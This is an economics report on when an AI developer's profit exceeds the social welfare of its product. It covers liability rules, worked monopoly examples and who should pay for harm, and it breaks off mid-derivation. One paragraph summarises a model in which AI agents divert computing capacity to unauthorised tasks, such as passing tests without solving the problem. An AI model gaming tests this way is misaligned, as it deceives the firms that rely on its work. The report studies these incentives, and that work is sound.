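# When an AI developer's expected profit exceeds the expected social welfare of its product

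## What profit, social welfare, external harm and liability mean here

The private value of an artificial intelligence (AI) product is the profit its developer makes, and its social value is what everyone gains from it minus what everyone loses. Users usually pay less than the product is worth to them, so the developer collects only part of the benefit, which lowers profit relative to social value. But the product may also harm people who neither sold nor bought it. If nobody compensates them, profit can exceed social value. Economists call such harm a negative externality. Their work on how accident law should deal with it goes back to Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner in the early 1970s, and economists who now write about AI use much of the same vocabulary.

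### One sale, from developer to victim

In this report's running example, the developer is a company that trains a coding model. The deployer is a software firm that pays for access to the model, builds a programming assistant on it and sells subscriptions. The user is the programmer who subscribes, and "customer" covers both deployer and user. Occasionally a subscriber is a fraudster who uses the assistant to build fake shops or phishing pages. A person who loses money to the fraudster is a third party, someone who has no dealings with either company.

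Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such cases, taken from operations that the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a network of fake dating apps and a series of data thefts followed by extortion. In one of the thefts, the attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. Attackers in the same group used a stolen AI access key to run further attacks for about three weeks, so the person doing the harm need not be a paying customer. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they are weak evidence of how often misuse happens.

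In an invented example, one month of the assistant is worth $100 to the average user, who pays $70 for it. The deployer pays the developer a $40 access fee out of that $70 and spends $20 on its own costs. The developer spends $10 on computing and $5 on monitoring for misuse. One month of use in every 2,000 leads to a fraud that costs an outsider $40,000.

Only the last figure is based on real data. The FBI's crime report for 2025 listed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those scams involved many kinds of AI tools, including voice clones and fake profiles. Expected harm, written h, is the probability that one unit of use harms third parties, times the size of that harm. Here it is $40,000 divided by 2,000, or $20.

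The developer's markup is its price minus the cost of producing one more unit, excluding liability. With a price of $40 and a unit cost of $15, the markup is $25. The developer's expected profit is the total markup on all units sold, minus fixed costs such as training the model and the damages it expects to pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) defines profit similarly for one model provider and several competing downstream firms. The provider's profit is access fees minus the cost of running the model and its spending on safety. Each downstream firm's profit is sales minus production costs, the access fee, its own safety spending and its losses from safety accidents, through reputation or penalties. Accidents reduce a company's profit only by the amount that company loses, and in the paper's basic setup the provider loses nothing directly.

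Treating companies as pure profit-seekers is a simplification. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use this assumption as a kind of worst case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but point out that companies consist of people who care what their products do.

### Adding everyone up

Consumer surplus is what the product is worth to its users beyond the price and any liability they expect to pay. In the example it is $100 minus $70, or $30. Social welfare, written W, is everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs, including harm to third parties. For one month of use, setting training costs aside:

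| | Victims bear the harm | Developer pays full damages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $25 | $5 |
| Deployer | $10 | $10 |
| User | $30 | $30 |
| Third parties | −$20 | $0 |
| **Social welfare (W)** | **$45** | **$45** |

The bottom line is the same in both columns because damages only transfer $20 from the developer to the victims. The fraud has already done its harm, and the payment changes who bears it. Prices cancel in the same way, because the $70 is a cost to the user and income to the deployer. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, leave prices out of their measure of welfare for this reason. Social welfare is therefore the $100 of value minus $35 of real costs and $20 of harm.

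The columns differ in the paid share, s, which is the fraction of expected harm that the developer and its customers expect to pay for. The paid share is zero in the left column and one in the right. Victims bear the unpaid share, r = 1 − s. The table holds prices fixed, though a developer facing damages would probably change them.

Collecting damages does use up resources, namely the time of lawyers, courts and the parties. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, cites estimates that these costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At one dollar per dollar received, moving $20 to the victims would use up another $20 and cut W from $45 to $25. A transfer is therefore worthwhile only if it changes what people do beforehand by enough to outweigh the cost of collecting it.

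W uses two conventions. First, although stolen money is also a transfer, from victim to thief, the example gives the thief's takings no weight, so the victim's loss counts in full. Second, a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, says that his welfare measure leaves aside whether the distribution is fair. Someone who thinks that harm to a bystander weighs more than an equal gain to a shareholder will find that W understates the problem.

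### People who can refuse and people who cannot

Some of the harm from an AI product falls on its user, as when a coding assistant deletes the user's own files. Users can protect themselves by refusing to buy or by insisting on a lower price. Shavell's survey defines the "full price" as the market price plus the accident losses that a buyer expects to bear. If buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they buy from the firm with the lowest full price, so firms take the right precautions even without liability.

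This depends heavily on what buyers know. Suppose they know the average risk across the industry but cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. A careful firm then cannot charge more for its care, and without liability no firm takes care. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much.

Third parties have no such defence, however well informed they are. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a household will pay at most the value of the AI product minus the harm it expects to suffer from using it. Harm from other people's use does not lower this limit, because the household suffers it whether or not it buys. In the running example, a user who expects $10 of damage to her own files will pay at most $90, and the $20 of expected harm to strangers does not reduce that amount. A single defect can harm both users and third parties. Askell and colleagues give the example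 of a brake fault that led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens and endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

In principle, outsiders could pay the developer to be more careful. If a factory's smoke does $1,000 of harm and a $100 filter would stop it, both sides gain from a deal in which the neighbour pays for the filter. The economist Ronald Coase stressed this possibility in 1960. But as Shavell notes, people cannot make such deals when they do not know in advance who will injure them, and large groups of victims find it hard to organise. Both obstacles apply to fraud, where victims do not know beforehand which subscriber to which coding assistant will rob them.

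### Strict liability, negligence and two kinds of decision

Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever its activity causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the standard courts set, called "due care". According to Shavell, negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

To compare the rules, economists separate care from activity level. Care is how safely each unit is made or used. Activity level is how many units people use.

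Start with care. Let x be spending on care per unit, p(x) the probability of an accident, and L the loss if one happens, so that h = p(x)L. (Shavell writes h for the loss itself.) The best level of care, x*, makes x + p(x)L as small as possible. Suppose the developer of the coding model can choose among three levels of monitoring:

| Monitoring per month of use | Chance of a fraud | Expected harm | Monitoring plus harm |
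|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 800 | $50 | $50 |
| $5 | 1 in 2,000 | $20 | $25 |
| $20 | 1 in 4,000 | $10 | $30 |

The best choice is to spend $5. Spending $20 would prevent more fraud, but the extra $15 would reduce harm by only $10. A developer that faces no liability would spend nothing. It would then earn $30 per month of use while W fell to $20, so the product would be worth more to the developer than to society.

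Both liability rules correct this. Under strict liability, the developer bears the total in the last column, so it spends $5 on care, which gives the smallest total. Under negligence, with due care set at $5, it also spends $5 and owes no damages, because spending less would expose it to $50 of expected damages and spending more would gain it nothing.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different levels of use. Even with the right monitoring, each month of use does $20 of expected harm. One more month therefore costs society $55: $10 of computing, $5 of monitoring, $20 of the deployer's costs and $20 of harm. Shavell's model assumes perfect competition, in which prices fall to the sellers' own costs. The price is $55 under strict liability, where those costs include damages, but $35 under negligence, because a careful developer pays no damages. A user who values the month at $45 will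 therefore buy under negligence, and society loses $10 on the sale, although the developer took every precaution a court could require. In symbols, people should use the quantity q at which the value of one more unit, u′(q), equals c + x* + p(x*)L, where c is the cost of production. Negligence leads them to use the larger quantity at which u′(q) equals only c + x*.

In theory, courts could treat too much activity as negligence. They would have to determine how much activity is desirable and how much took place, and Shavell suggests that this difficulty may be why they don't try. For a similar reason, the negligence standard leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) and perhaps much of a developer's internal testing. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm.

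Strict liability works as described only if injurers can pay what they owe. It also compensates victims, which weakens their reasons to protect themselves. Courts can deny damages to careless victims, but that doesn't limit how much victims expose themselves to the risk, and Shavell shows that no liability rule based on care alone leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. For fraud against people who have never heard of the product, controlling the developer's behaviour seems more important than controlling the victims', which favours strict liability.

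A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. In the example, it would be $20 per month of use with $5 of monitoring and $50 with none, due whether or not a fraud took place. The developer would choose the same care as under strict liability, and the price would again include the remaining harm. To set the tax, however, the state must estimate the expected harm in advance, while a court applying strict liability can measure the actual loss afterward.

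### Whose expectations

This arithmetic assumes that everyone agrees on the one-in-2,000 chance, but people often disagree about probabilities like this for AI. Guerreiro and colleagues note that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, are split. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown.

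Suppose the developer thinks every probability in the monitoring table is ten times too high. Under strict liability, it now expects to pay $5 in damages without monitoring, or $7 with it ($5 for monitoring and $2 in damages). The same liability rule therefore no longer leads it to monitor, and it expects to earn $25 per month of use. By society's estimate, skipping monitoring brings $50 in expected damages and a loss of $20.

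Guerreiro and colleagues prove a general version of this. Taxing harm after it happens leads the developer to the socially best decisions if the developer shares society's beliefs, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Taxing expected harm in advance, at the regulator's estimate, does not fully solve the problem either, because the right tax in their model also depends on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot see. They predict the developer's behaviour from the developer's own beliefs and judge welfare by a social planner's beliefs. They assume, rather than show, that developers are the more optimistic side.

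### The market failure in the *International AI Safety Report*

In less formal terms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns of a possible market failure in which companies' incentives don't match the socially optimal level of risk mitigation. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the potential harms fall on third parties. For example, people depicted in AI-made intimate imagery without their consent suffer psychological and social harm. In such cases, "the cost to develop a product does not represent its total societal cost."

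This is the textbook externality, though the report doesn't estimate its size. Its wording is also more about care, meaning how much companies spend on reducing risk, than about how much people should use the product. Bengio and colleagues take no firm position on the legal remedy. They doubt that existing law, under which victims can already sue, fits general-purpose AI well, partly because a victim may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and partly because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

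## When expected profit exceeds expected welfare

Without monitoring, the programming assistant earned its developer $30 per month of use, while social welfare was $20. The formula below gives the general condition under which expected profit exceeds expected social welfare. It is this report's own derivation from standard definitions and uses the same measure of social welfare as Shavell's 1980 article.

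For simplicity, let the developer sell directly to users. It sells q units at price P. Each unit costs c to produce and does h of expected harm to third parties, and V is what all q units together are worth to users. The developer expects to pay a fraction a of the harm and users a fraction b, so the paid share is s = a + b. Then:

- profit = Pq − cq − ahq
- CS = V − Pq − bhq
- W = V − cq − hq

Adding profit to consumer surplus cancels the price and leaves V − cq − shq. This is larger than W by the harm that neither side of the sale pays for, rhq. Therefore

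**W = profit + CS − r·h·q**

and profit exceeds welfare exactly when unpaid harm is greater than consumer surplus.

Fixed costs such as training lower profit and W by the same amount, so they don't affect the gap. If a deployer stands between developer and user, its profit is added to consumer surplus when calculating the gap. For the unmonitored assistant, the user's $30 surplus and the deployer's $10 profit came to $40 and the harm was $50, so the developer's profit exceeded welfare by $10. All of these are expected values, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about W.

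Whether private gains exceed W depends on whose gains are counted. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) groups developers, deployers and users together as the people who keep the benefits of AI while outsiders bear many of the costs. Their joint gain exceeds W whenever any harm goes uncompensated. The developer's profit alone exceeds W only if the uncompensated harm exceeds everyone else's gains.

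Some models leave that second comparison out. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm that deploys AI expects to lose p·L to security breaches, where p is the probability of a breach and L is the firm's loss from one. Outsiders expect to lose a further e·p·L. Welfare is the firm's profit minus outsiders' losses, with no consumer surplus included, so profit exceeds welfare whenever e is above zero. Guerreiro and colleagues get the same result because their developer is a monopolist that charges every household the most it would pay, which leaves consumer surplus at zero.

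### A monopoly example

Suppose a developer sells a model with no close rivals. Demand is P = 100 − q, so the developer can sell 10 units at a price of 90 or 40 units at a price of 60. Each unit costs 20 to produce and causes expected harm of 60 to third parties, who receive no compensation.

To sell one more unit, the developer must lower the price of all the others, so an extra unit brings in only 100 − 2q. It stops when this equals its cost of 20, at 40 units and a price of 60. Its profit is 40 × 40 = 1,600. Consumer surplus is the triangle between the demand curve and the price, half of 40 × 40, or 800. The harm to outsiders is 60 × 40 = 2,400, which equals the combined gain of the developer and its users, so W is zero.

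If the developer has to pay for half the harm, each unit costs it 50 instead of 20. It raises the price to 75 and sells 25 units.

| Paid share (s) | Units sold | Price | Profit | CS | Unpaid harm | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 75 | 625 | 312.5 | 750 | 187.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Making the developer pay for half the harm raises welfare considerably, but profit is still more than three times welfare. With these numbers, profit exceeds welfare until the developer pays for eight ninths of the harm. Welfare is lower in the last row than in the middle one because the developer's markup already holds sales down, and full damages reduce them too far.

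### Three different problems

The claims that profit exceeds welfare, that a profitable launch lowers welfare, and that the developer sells too much are easy to confuse, but some can be true while others are false. In the next table, only the harm per unit, h, changes. The paid share is zero throughout, so the developer always sells 40 units and earns 1,600. The best quantity is 80 − h, at which the last buyer values the product at exactly its production cost plus its harm.

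| Harm per unit (h) | Profit | W | Units sold | Best quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 40 | 70 |
| 30 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 400 | 40 | 30 |
| 70 | 1,600 | −400 | 40 | 10 |

Profit exceeds welfare once h passes 20. The developer sells too much only once h passes 40, and the launch lowers welfare only once h passes 60.

At h = 40, profit is twice welfare, but the developer sells the right amount. The last buyer values the product at 60, and the unit costs society 60 (20 in production and 40 in harm). At h = 30, profit still exceeds welfare, but society would gain if the developer sold more. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* gives the usual view that products with negative externalities "tend to be overproduced". This holds in a competitive market, where the price is no higher than the sellers'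 own costs. A developer with a large markup overproduces only if the harm per unit exceeds the markup.

Overselling can also occur when profit is below welfare. If many competing sellers offered this model at its cost of 20, people would use 80 units, sellers would earn no profit and consumer surplus would be 3,200. With h = 10, W would be 2,400, but the best quantity would still be 70, so people would use 10 units too many.

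The remedies differ too. At h = 70, a ban would raise W from −400 to zero, and limiting sales to the 10 units that users value most would raise it to 50. At h = 40, any limit on sales would lower W, even though expected profit exceeds it.

Training costs complicate this. Suppose h is 40 and training the model costs 1,000. The developer expects a profit of 600, so it goes ahead, but W is 800 − 1,000 = −200. Society would have been better off if nobody had trained the model. Once the money is spent, selling 40 units is the best anyone can do, so a regulator that looks only at the model's release would miss the mistake of building it.

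Guerreiro and colleagues' model shows a similar pattern for release decisions. In it, the developer suffers as much from the external harm as each of the N households does. Let v be the product's value to a user, minus any harm to that user, and let e be the harm that each unit of use does to each person. The developer releases the finished product if v is at least e. Society gains only if v is at least (N + 1)e, because all N households and the developer suffer the harm.

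With 999 households and v = $100, society gains if each unit of use costs each person less than 10 cents, but the developer is willing to release the product at any cost per person up to $100. Between these limits, it releases products that lower welfare. Outside them, it makes the same choice as a planner who cares about everyone. Even when releasing the product is the right choice, the developer gains more than society does. At 5 cents per person, it gains $99.95 on each unit while society gains $50. The range of bad releases is so wide because the harm spreads over the whole population, while the developer bears only a thousandth of it. The range would be much narrower for a product whose harm fell on a few people.

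### Benefits the developer cannot capture

Consumer surplus is only one of the benefits that a developer does not collect. Other developers may also learn from its model, and a scientist may use the model to make a discovery that benefits people who never use AI. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) counts positive and negative externalities, as well as consumer surplus, in working out how welfare changes when a language model becomes more of a public good. When there are such benefits to others, profit exceeds welfare only if the harm the developer does not pay for is greater than all the benefits it does not collect combined.

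Some people conclude that developers are more likely to launch too little than too much. Whether they are right depends on the shares of a model's benefit and harm that go to its developer. Let B be the total benefit of a finished model after running costs, and H its total expected harm. The developer captures a share k of the benefit and bears a share s of the harm, so it launches if kB is greater than sH, or equivalently if B is greater than s/k times H. Society gains if B is greater than H.

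If the developer's share of the benefits, k, is greater than its share of the harm, s, it launches too readily. With k = 1/2 and s = 1/10, it launches any model whose benefits exceed a fifth of the harm. A model with benefits of 30 and harm of 100 earns the developer 15 − 10 = 5 but leaves society worse off by 70. If s is greater than k, the developer is too reluctant to launch. With k = 1/10 and s = 1/2, it would lose 20 by launching a model with benefits of 300 and harm of 100, so it would hold the model back and society would miss a net gain of 200. When the shares are equal, the developer makes the right launch decision, even if both shares are tiny.

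Innovators do seem to capture a small share of the social value of most innovations. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that they kept only about 3% of what society gained from major new technologies between 1950 and 2000 (cited in Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026).

Their own survey suggests something similar for AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50. Across 115 million adult users, that comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. (The figure is already net of the price, because someone who gives up a chatbot also saves the subscription.) A later survey, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026. The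 companies' consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that developers collect at most about 8% of what consumer chatbots are worth to Americans, and less after costs. The comparison is rough. The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, although nearly half of the respondents use the tools at work. Valuations also vary widely. Half of users would give up their chatbots for about $11 a month, but 12% refused even $500, so the true average may be higher. Even so, Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that the developer captures all of the value looks far from true of today's consumer market.

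A low k does not by itself remove the worry about harmful launches, because it matters only in comparison with s. A developer that captures 3% of the benefits and pays for none of the harm will still launch every model that has any benefit. If it pays for 1% of the harm, it will launch whenever the benefits exceed a third of the harm. Nordhaus's estimate is a stronger argument against full liability, since a developer that captured 3% of the benefits and paid for all of the harm would launch only if the benefits were more than 33 times the harm. The estimate is also an average over major advances, and the share captured by the developer of a new voice-cloning tool may be very different.

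For the consumer market as a whole, the surveys imply that unpaid harm to Americans would have to exceed $183 billion a year before the developers' joint profit from these tools exceeded their value to the country. The $893 million in AI-related scam losses that the FBI counted for 2025 is half a percent of that. But complaints to the FBI leave out much of the harm, and they don't cover rare disasters. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines a system whose deployment carries a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. About 90 such deployments a year would cause enough expected harm to offset the whole consumer surplus. Nobody knows whether his probability is realistic, and whether profit exceeds welfare for the sector depends largely on numbers like it.

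A developer pays the full cost of training but captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a model has benefits of 100, harm of 50 and a training cost of 10, and the developer's shares of the benefits (k) and the harm (s) are both 1/10. Society would gain 40, but the developer would lose 5 and would not build the model. When k and s are equal, a developer therefore makes good decisions about releasing finished models but builds too few new ones.

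Second, excusing developers from paying for most of the harm they cause may make up for the benefits they fail to capture, but it also removes their reason to take cheap precautions. In the monitoring example, spending $5 cut the expected harm from $50 to $20. A developer that pays for a tenth of the harm saves only $3 by monitoring, less than the $5 cost, so it doesn't monitor.

Weil makes a similar objection to the uncaptured-benefits argument. He says the argument makes sense only if charging developers for their risks would reduce outside benefits more than outside harm, and if governments had no better way to reward those benefits. He thinks grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of development that help outsiders are better ways. If developers can make their systems safer without making them much less useful, liability will mostly lead them to do that.

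This argument seems right about care but less convincing about whether developers would still build. Weil argued in 2025 that incentives to invest would remain very strong even if developers bore all the risk, but he offered no figures. With a captured share of 3%, a valuable product could easily become unprofitable, and the subsidies would then have to be large and well targeted. Tort law may already make some allowance for this. In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), Hylton argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on outsiders.

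### Sales taken from rivals

A developer's profit can exceed its contribution to welfare even if its product harms nobody, because some of the profit may come from a rival. Suppose an established developer sells 40 units at a price of 60 and a unit cost of 20. A second developer spends 500 on training an equally good model and takes half of those sales at the same price. It earns 800 on them, or 300 after training costs, while the first developer loses 800. Users get the same quality at the same price, so total welfare falls by the 500 spent on training the second model.

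Economists call this business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show that one more firm in a market of N firms changes welfare by

the newcomer's profit + N × (P − c) × (change in each firm's output).

Existing firms normally sell less when another enters, so the last factor is negative and entry is worth more to the newcomer than to society. If price equals the cost of one more unit, the second term is zero, because a rival that loses a sale saves as much in costs as the unit was worth. Developers that need a markup to recover their training costs must charge more than that, so for them the term is normally not zero.

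The resulting excess can be large. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The waste is smaller than these numbers suggest, at 7.8% and 3.8% of the surplus that the market could generate. New firms also add variety without capturing all of its value, which pushes toward too little entry. Under one common model of demand, this effect always outweighs business stealing and too few firms enter, while under others business stealing always outweighs it.

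So the direction is an empirical matter. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was one of the first attempts to measure the effect, using data on advertising prices, station numbers and listening in 135 American metropolitan areas. For AI, the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides a hint. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued their tools, and people who used several did not value them significantly more. The researchers suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, a new chatbot much like the others takes many of its customers from rivals and adds much less than its share of the $183 billion.

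Rivalry affects the harm side in the same way. If the new model only takes over 20 units of use that would have done the same harm anyway, its launch adds no harm. If the old model did 60 of harm per unit and the new one does 30, the launch prevents 600 of harm, and W rises by 100 after training costs. For a product that replaces another, every term in the identity should therefore measure the change from what would have happened without it. A careless developer could argue that criminals would otherwise have used someone else's model, but this excuse holds only to the extent that the other model would have helped them.

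### Lost wages

Suppose a translator used to charge $300 for a job and now charges $200, because the client could use an AI model instead. The translator loses $100 and the client gains $100. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works through prices. It moves money between them and leaves W unchanged, so it does not belong in h. Making the developer pay the translator's $100 would discourage the product even though society lost nothing overall.

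External harm in the strict sense reduces total welfare. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists examples including misinformation that pollutes what everyone reads and consistent errors in hiring, lending and healthcare. If a hospital treats the wrong patients because of a faulty model, the treatment is wasted and nobody gains what the patients lose.

The accounting is harder when the translator loses the job altogether. Say the client pays $60 for the model's translation, which costs the developer $20 to produce, and the translator uses the free time for other work worth $150. The client gains $240, the developer gains $40 and the translator loses $150, so society gains $130. Profit plus consumer surplus comes to $280 because it leaves out the translator's loss, which one has to subtract just as one subtracts a rival's lost profit. The amount to subtract depends on what the translator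 does next. It is zero if the translator finds equally well-paid work, but it could be nearly the whole wage if the translator spends a year unemployed.

Price effects can also change efficiency when the economy is already inefficient in some other way. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem, and the firms cannot directly stop them. As the agents divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

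In this model, labour and useful AI work complement each other. When all firms invest in more AI capacity, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. No single firm accounts for this, because its own investment barely moves wages. If firms controlled their agents, the wage increase would be a harmless transfer. Because they do not, it lowers welfare, and this loss adds to the direct effect of a greater risk of disaster.

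The result depends on the model's assumptions. If firms hire workers before the agents divide up the capacity, the wage effect disappears, though the effects of the shared risk remain. With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, more AI in the industry that makes devices leaves software relatively scarce and raises its price, so software agents do more useful work, total diversion falls and the market invests too little. The model is stylised and wages rise in it, so it gives little support to the idea that lost wages are an external harm. But it does show that one cannot dismiss a price effect without checking what else is wrong in the market.

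### Models that developers give away

A developer that publishes a model's weights for free may earn nothing from it. In the monopoly example, suppose users run the free model on their own computers at a cost of 20 per unit. They will use 80 units, and consumer surplus will be 3,200. W is then 3,200 − 80h.

The developer's profit is zero, so it exceeds welfare only when the launch lowers welfare (W is negative), which happens when h is above 40. But people overuse the model as soon as there is any unpaid harm, because no markup limits use. At h = 30, people use 80 units when 50 would be best, and W is 800, compared with 1,200 if the developer had sold the model at the monopoly price. Giving the model away is better for society than selling it only when h is below 20. A free chatbot that runs on the developer's computers leads to even more use, since people will use it even when they value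 a unit at less than the 20 it costs.

Companies that give a model away usually get something in return. They may sell hosting, attract staff or weaken a competitor, and these gains count as profit even though the model is free. A gain from weakening a competitor is again partly business stealing.

A free model can also cause harm through a long chain of events. Weil thinks that Meta could plausibly be liable if it published the weights of its Llama 4 model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. He contrasts this with a case in which Chinese laboratories learn from Llama 4, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and a system that OpenAI releases too early hurts someone. Meta's decision would have contributed to that injury, but he considers it implausible that Meta would be liable.

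## Whether it matters if the developer or the user pays

The formula for the gap between profit and welfare is the same however a court divides the paid share, s, between the developer and its users. Under certain conditions, the law could make either side pay with the same result.

### Why the split might not matter

In the monopoly example, demand is P = 100 − q, each unit costs 20 to produce, and each unit does 60 of harm. The developer charged 75 when it had to pay for half of that harm, or 30 per unit. If users owe the 30 instead, they are willing to pay 30 less for each unit, so demand falls to P = 70 − q and the developer's most profitable price is 45.

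| | Price | User's liability | Full price | Units sold | Profit | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 75 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 625 | 187.5 |
| User pays | 45 | 30 | 75 | 25 | 625 | 187.5 |

Whether the developer or the user pays for harm changes only the product's listed price. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether a shop or its customers hand a sales tax to the government. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) cites a 1976 article by the economist Koichi Hamada for the idea that the price plus the user's expected liability can reflect a product's full social cost.

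The argument depends on five conditions. Users must foresee the damages they may owe, or they will not ask for a lower price. They must be able to pay those damages in full, or they will ignore the part they cannot pay. They must know how safe the product is, or the developer gains nothing by making it safer. The price must be free to change. Finally, users must be equally careful whether they or the developer pays, which is the condition least likely to hold.

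### Where the argument fails

Suppose one unit in 100 leads to harm of 6,000. The law charges the user half of that, 3,000, but she owns only 1,000. Her expected payment is then 10 per unit instead of 30. Demand is P = 90 − q, so the developer charges 55 and sells 35 units. Its profit almost doubles, from 625 to 1,225, while W falls from 187.5 to 87.5. A developer with solvent competitors for the court's attention therefore has little to fear, but one whose customers are poor has a strong reason to prefer that the law charge them. (Developers can run out of money too, which is a separate problem.)

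Poor foresight has the same effect on sales. If users can pay the whole 30 but expect to pay only 10, they again buy 35 units at 55, and W is again 87.5. They expect a surplus of 612.5, but after paying the damages they are 87.5 worse off than if they had bought nothing.

A different problem arises when users cannot see a safety measure. In the monitoring example, if users owe the damages and can see the monitoring, they will pay up to $30 more for a monitored model, so the developer will spend the $5. If they cannot see it, the developer skips it and users learn to expect $50 of liability, which lowers the price the developer can charge. Making the developer pay the damages avoids this, because spending $5 on monitoring then saves it $30 in damages.

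The split also matters when the price is fixed. If the developer must charge 60, it sells 40 units when it owes the 30 itself, but only 10 when users owe it, because their full price is then 90. With these numbers the developer earns 400 either way, but W is zero when the developer owes the 30 and 150 when users do. The problem is most obvious with free products, because a developer that gives its chatbot away cannot cut the price to offset a new liability on users unless it starts paying them.

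Finally, suppose a user can spend 2 per unit on checking the product's output, which reduces the expected harm from 60 to 40. If she owes half the damages, she checks, because spending 2 saves her 10. If the developer owes all the damages, checking saves her nothing. A contract could require her to check, but the developer could enforce it only if it can find out whether she did.

### Residual liability

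Hay and Spier worked out which rule is best when some of these conditions fail. Guns are their main example. The maker spends x per unit on safety features, such as a lock, and the buyer spends y on precautions, such as safe storage. A unit injures someone with probability π(x, y), which falls as either kind of spending rises, and an injury does d of damage. Buyers can see x before they buy, but makers cannot see y. If P(z) is the value of the zth unit, society wants the safety features, precautions and quantity that maximise the sum over all units of

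P(z) − x − y − π(x, y)d.

If buyers can pay d in full, the best rule charges them alone. A buyer who expects to pay for any injury takes the right precautions, but she would have no reason to be careful if the law charged the maker instead. She will also pay more for a safety feature whenever it saves her more in damages than it costs, so competing makers offer it. She buys the right quantity because the purchase price plus the damages she expects to pay covers the product's full cost to society.

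When buyers' assets w are less than d, user-only liability leads them to take too few precautions, want cheap and dangerous products, and buy too many of them. Hay and Spier show that, if all buyers are alike, the best form of strict liability is then residual liability, under which the user pays what she can, w, and the maker pays the remaining d − w. The user is still too careless because she risks only w, and no damages award can make her risk more than she owns. But the maker and user together bear all of d, which corrects both the safety features and the quantity bought.

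In the earlier example, where the user could pay only 10 of the 30, the developer would pay the other 20 under residual liability. It would then sell 25 units again, and W would return to 187.5. A tax or compulsory insurance could also correct the quantity sold, but Hay and Spier point out that neither alone would lead makers to design safer products or buyers to take more care.

Their market is perfectly competitive, and this matters a great deal for the running example. Suppose the law now charges for all 60 of the harm and users can pay 30 of it:

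| | Units sold | W |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, user-only liability | 50 | −250 |
| Competition, residual liability | 20 | 200 |
| Monopoly, user-only liability | 25 | 187.5 |
| Monopoly, residual liability | 10 | 150 |

Under competition, residual liability leads to the best quantity, 20 units. Under monopoly, it does worse than charging users alone, because the developer's markup already keeps sales low. Hay and Spier acknowledge that the price change "may not be efficient" under imperfect competition and leave the matter to later work. Few companies sell the most capable AI models, so Hay and Spier's result supports residual liability less firmly for AI than for products such as lawnmowers. However, the comparison above leaves out the effect of residual liability on safety features.

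### Users who differ in how much harm they do

Most users of a coding model harm nobody, but a few commit fraud. Hay and Spier isolate the effect of this difference on prices by assuming that users have no assets, that neither sellers nor users can change the probability of harm, and that production costs nothing. Sellers cannot tell harmful users from safe ones, so everyone pays the same price.

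Let D_H and D_L be the quantities that harmful and safe users buy, and Δ_H and Δ_L the expected harm from one unit in the hands of each. D′ is the change in a group's purchases when the price rises slightly. The best single price equals the harm done by one more unit sold, the marginal harm:

p* = (Δ_H·D_H′ + Δ_L·D_L′) / (D_H′ + D_L′)

Under residual liability, a competitive price covers the maker's average liability, so it equals the harm done by the average unit:

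p_R = (Δ_H·D_H + Δ_L·D_L) / (D_H + D_L)

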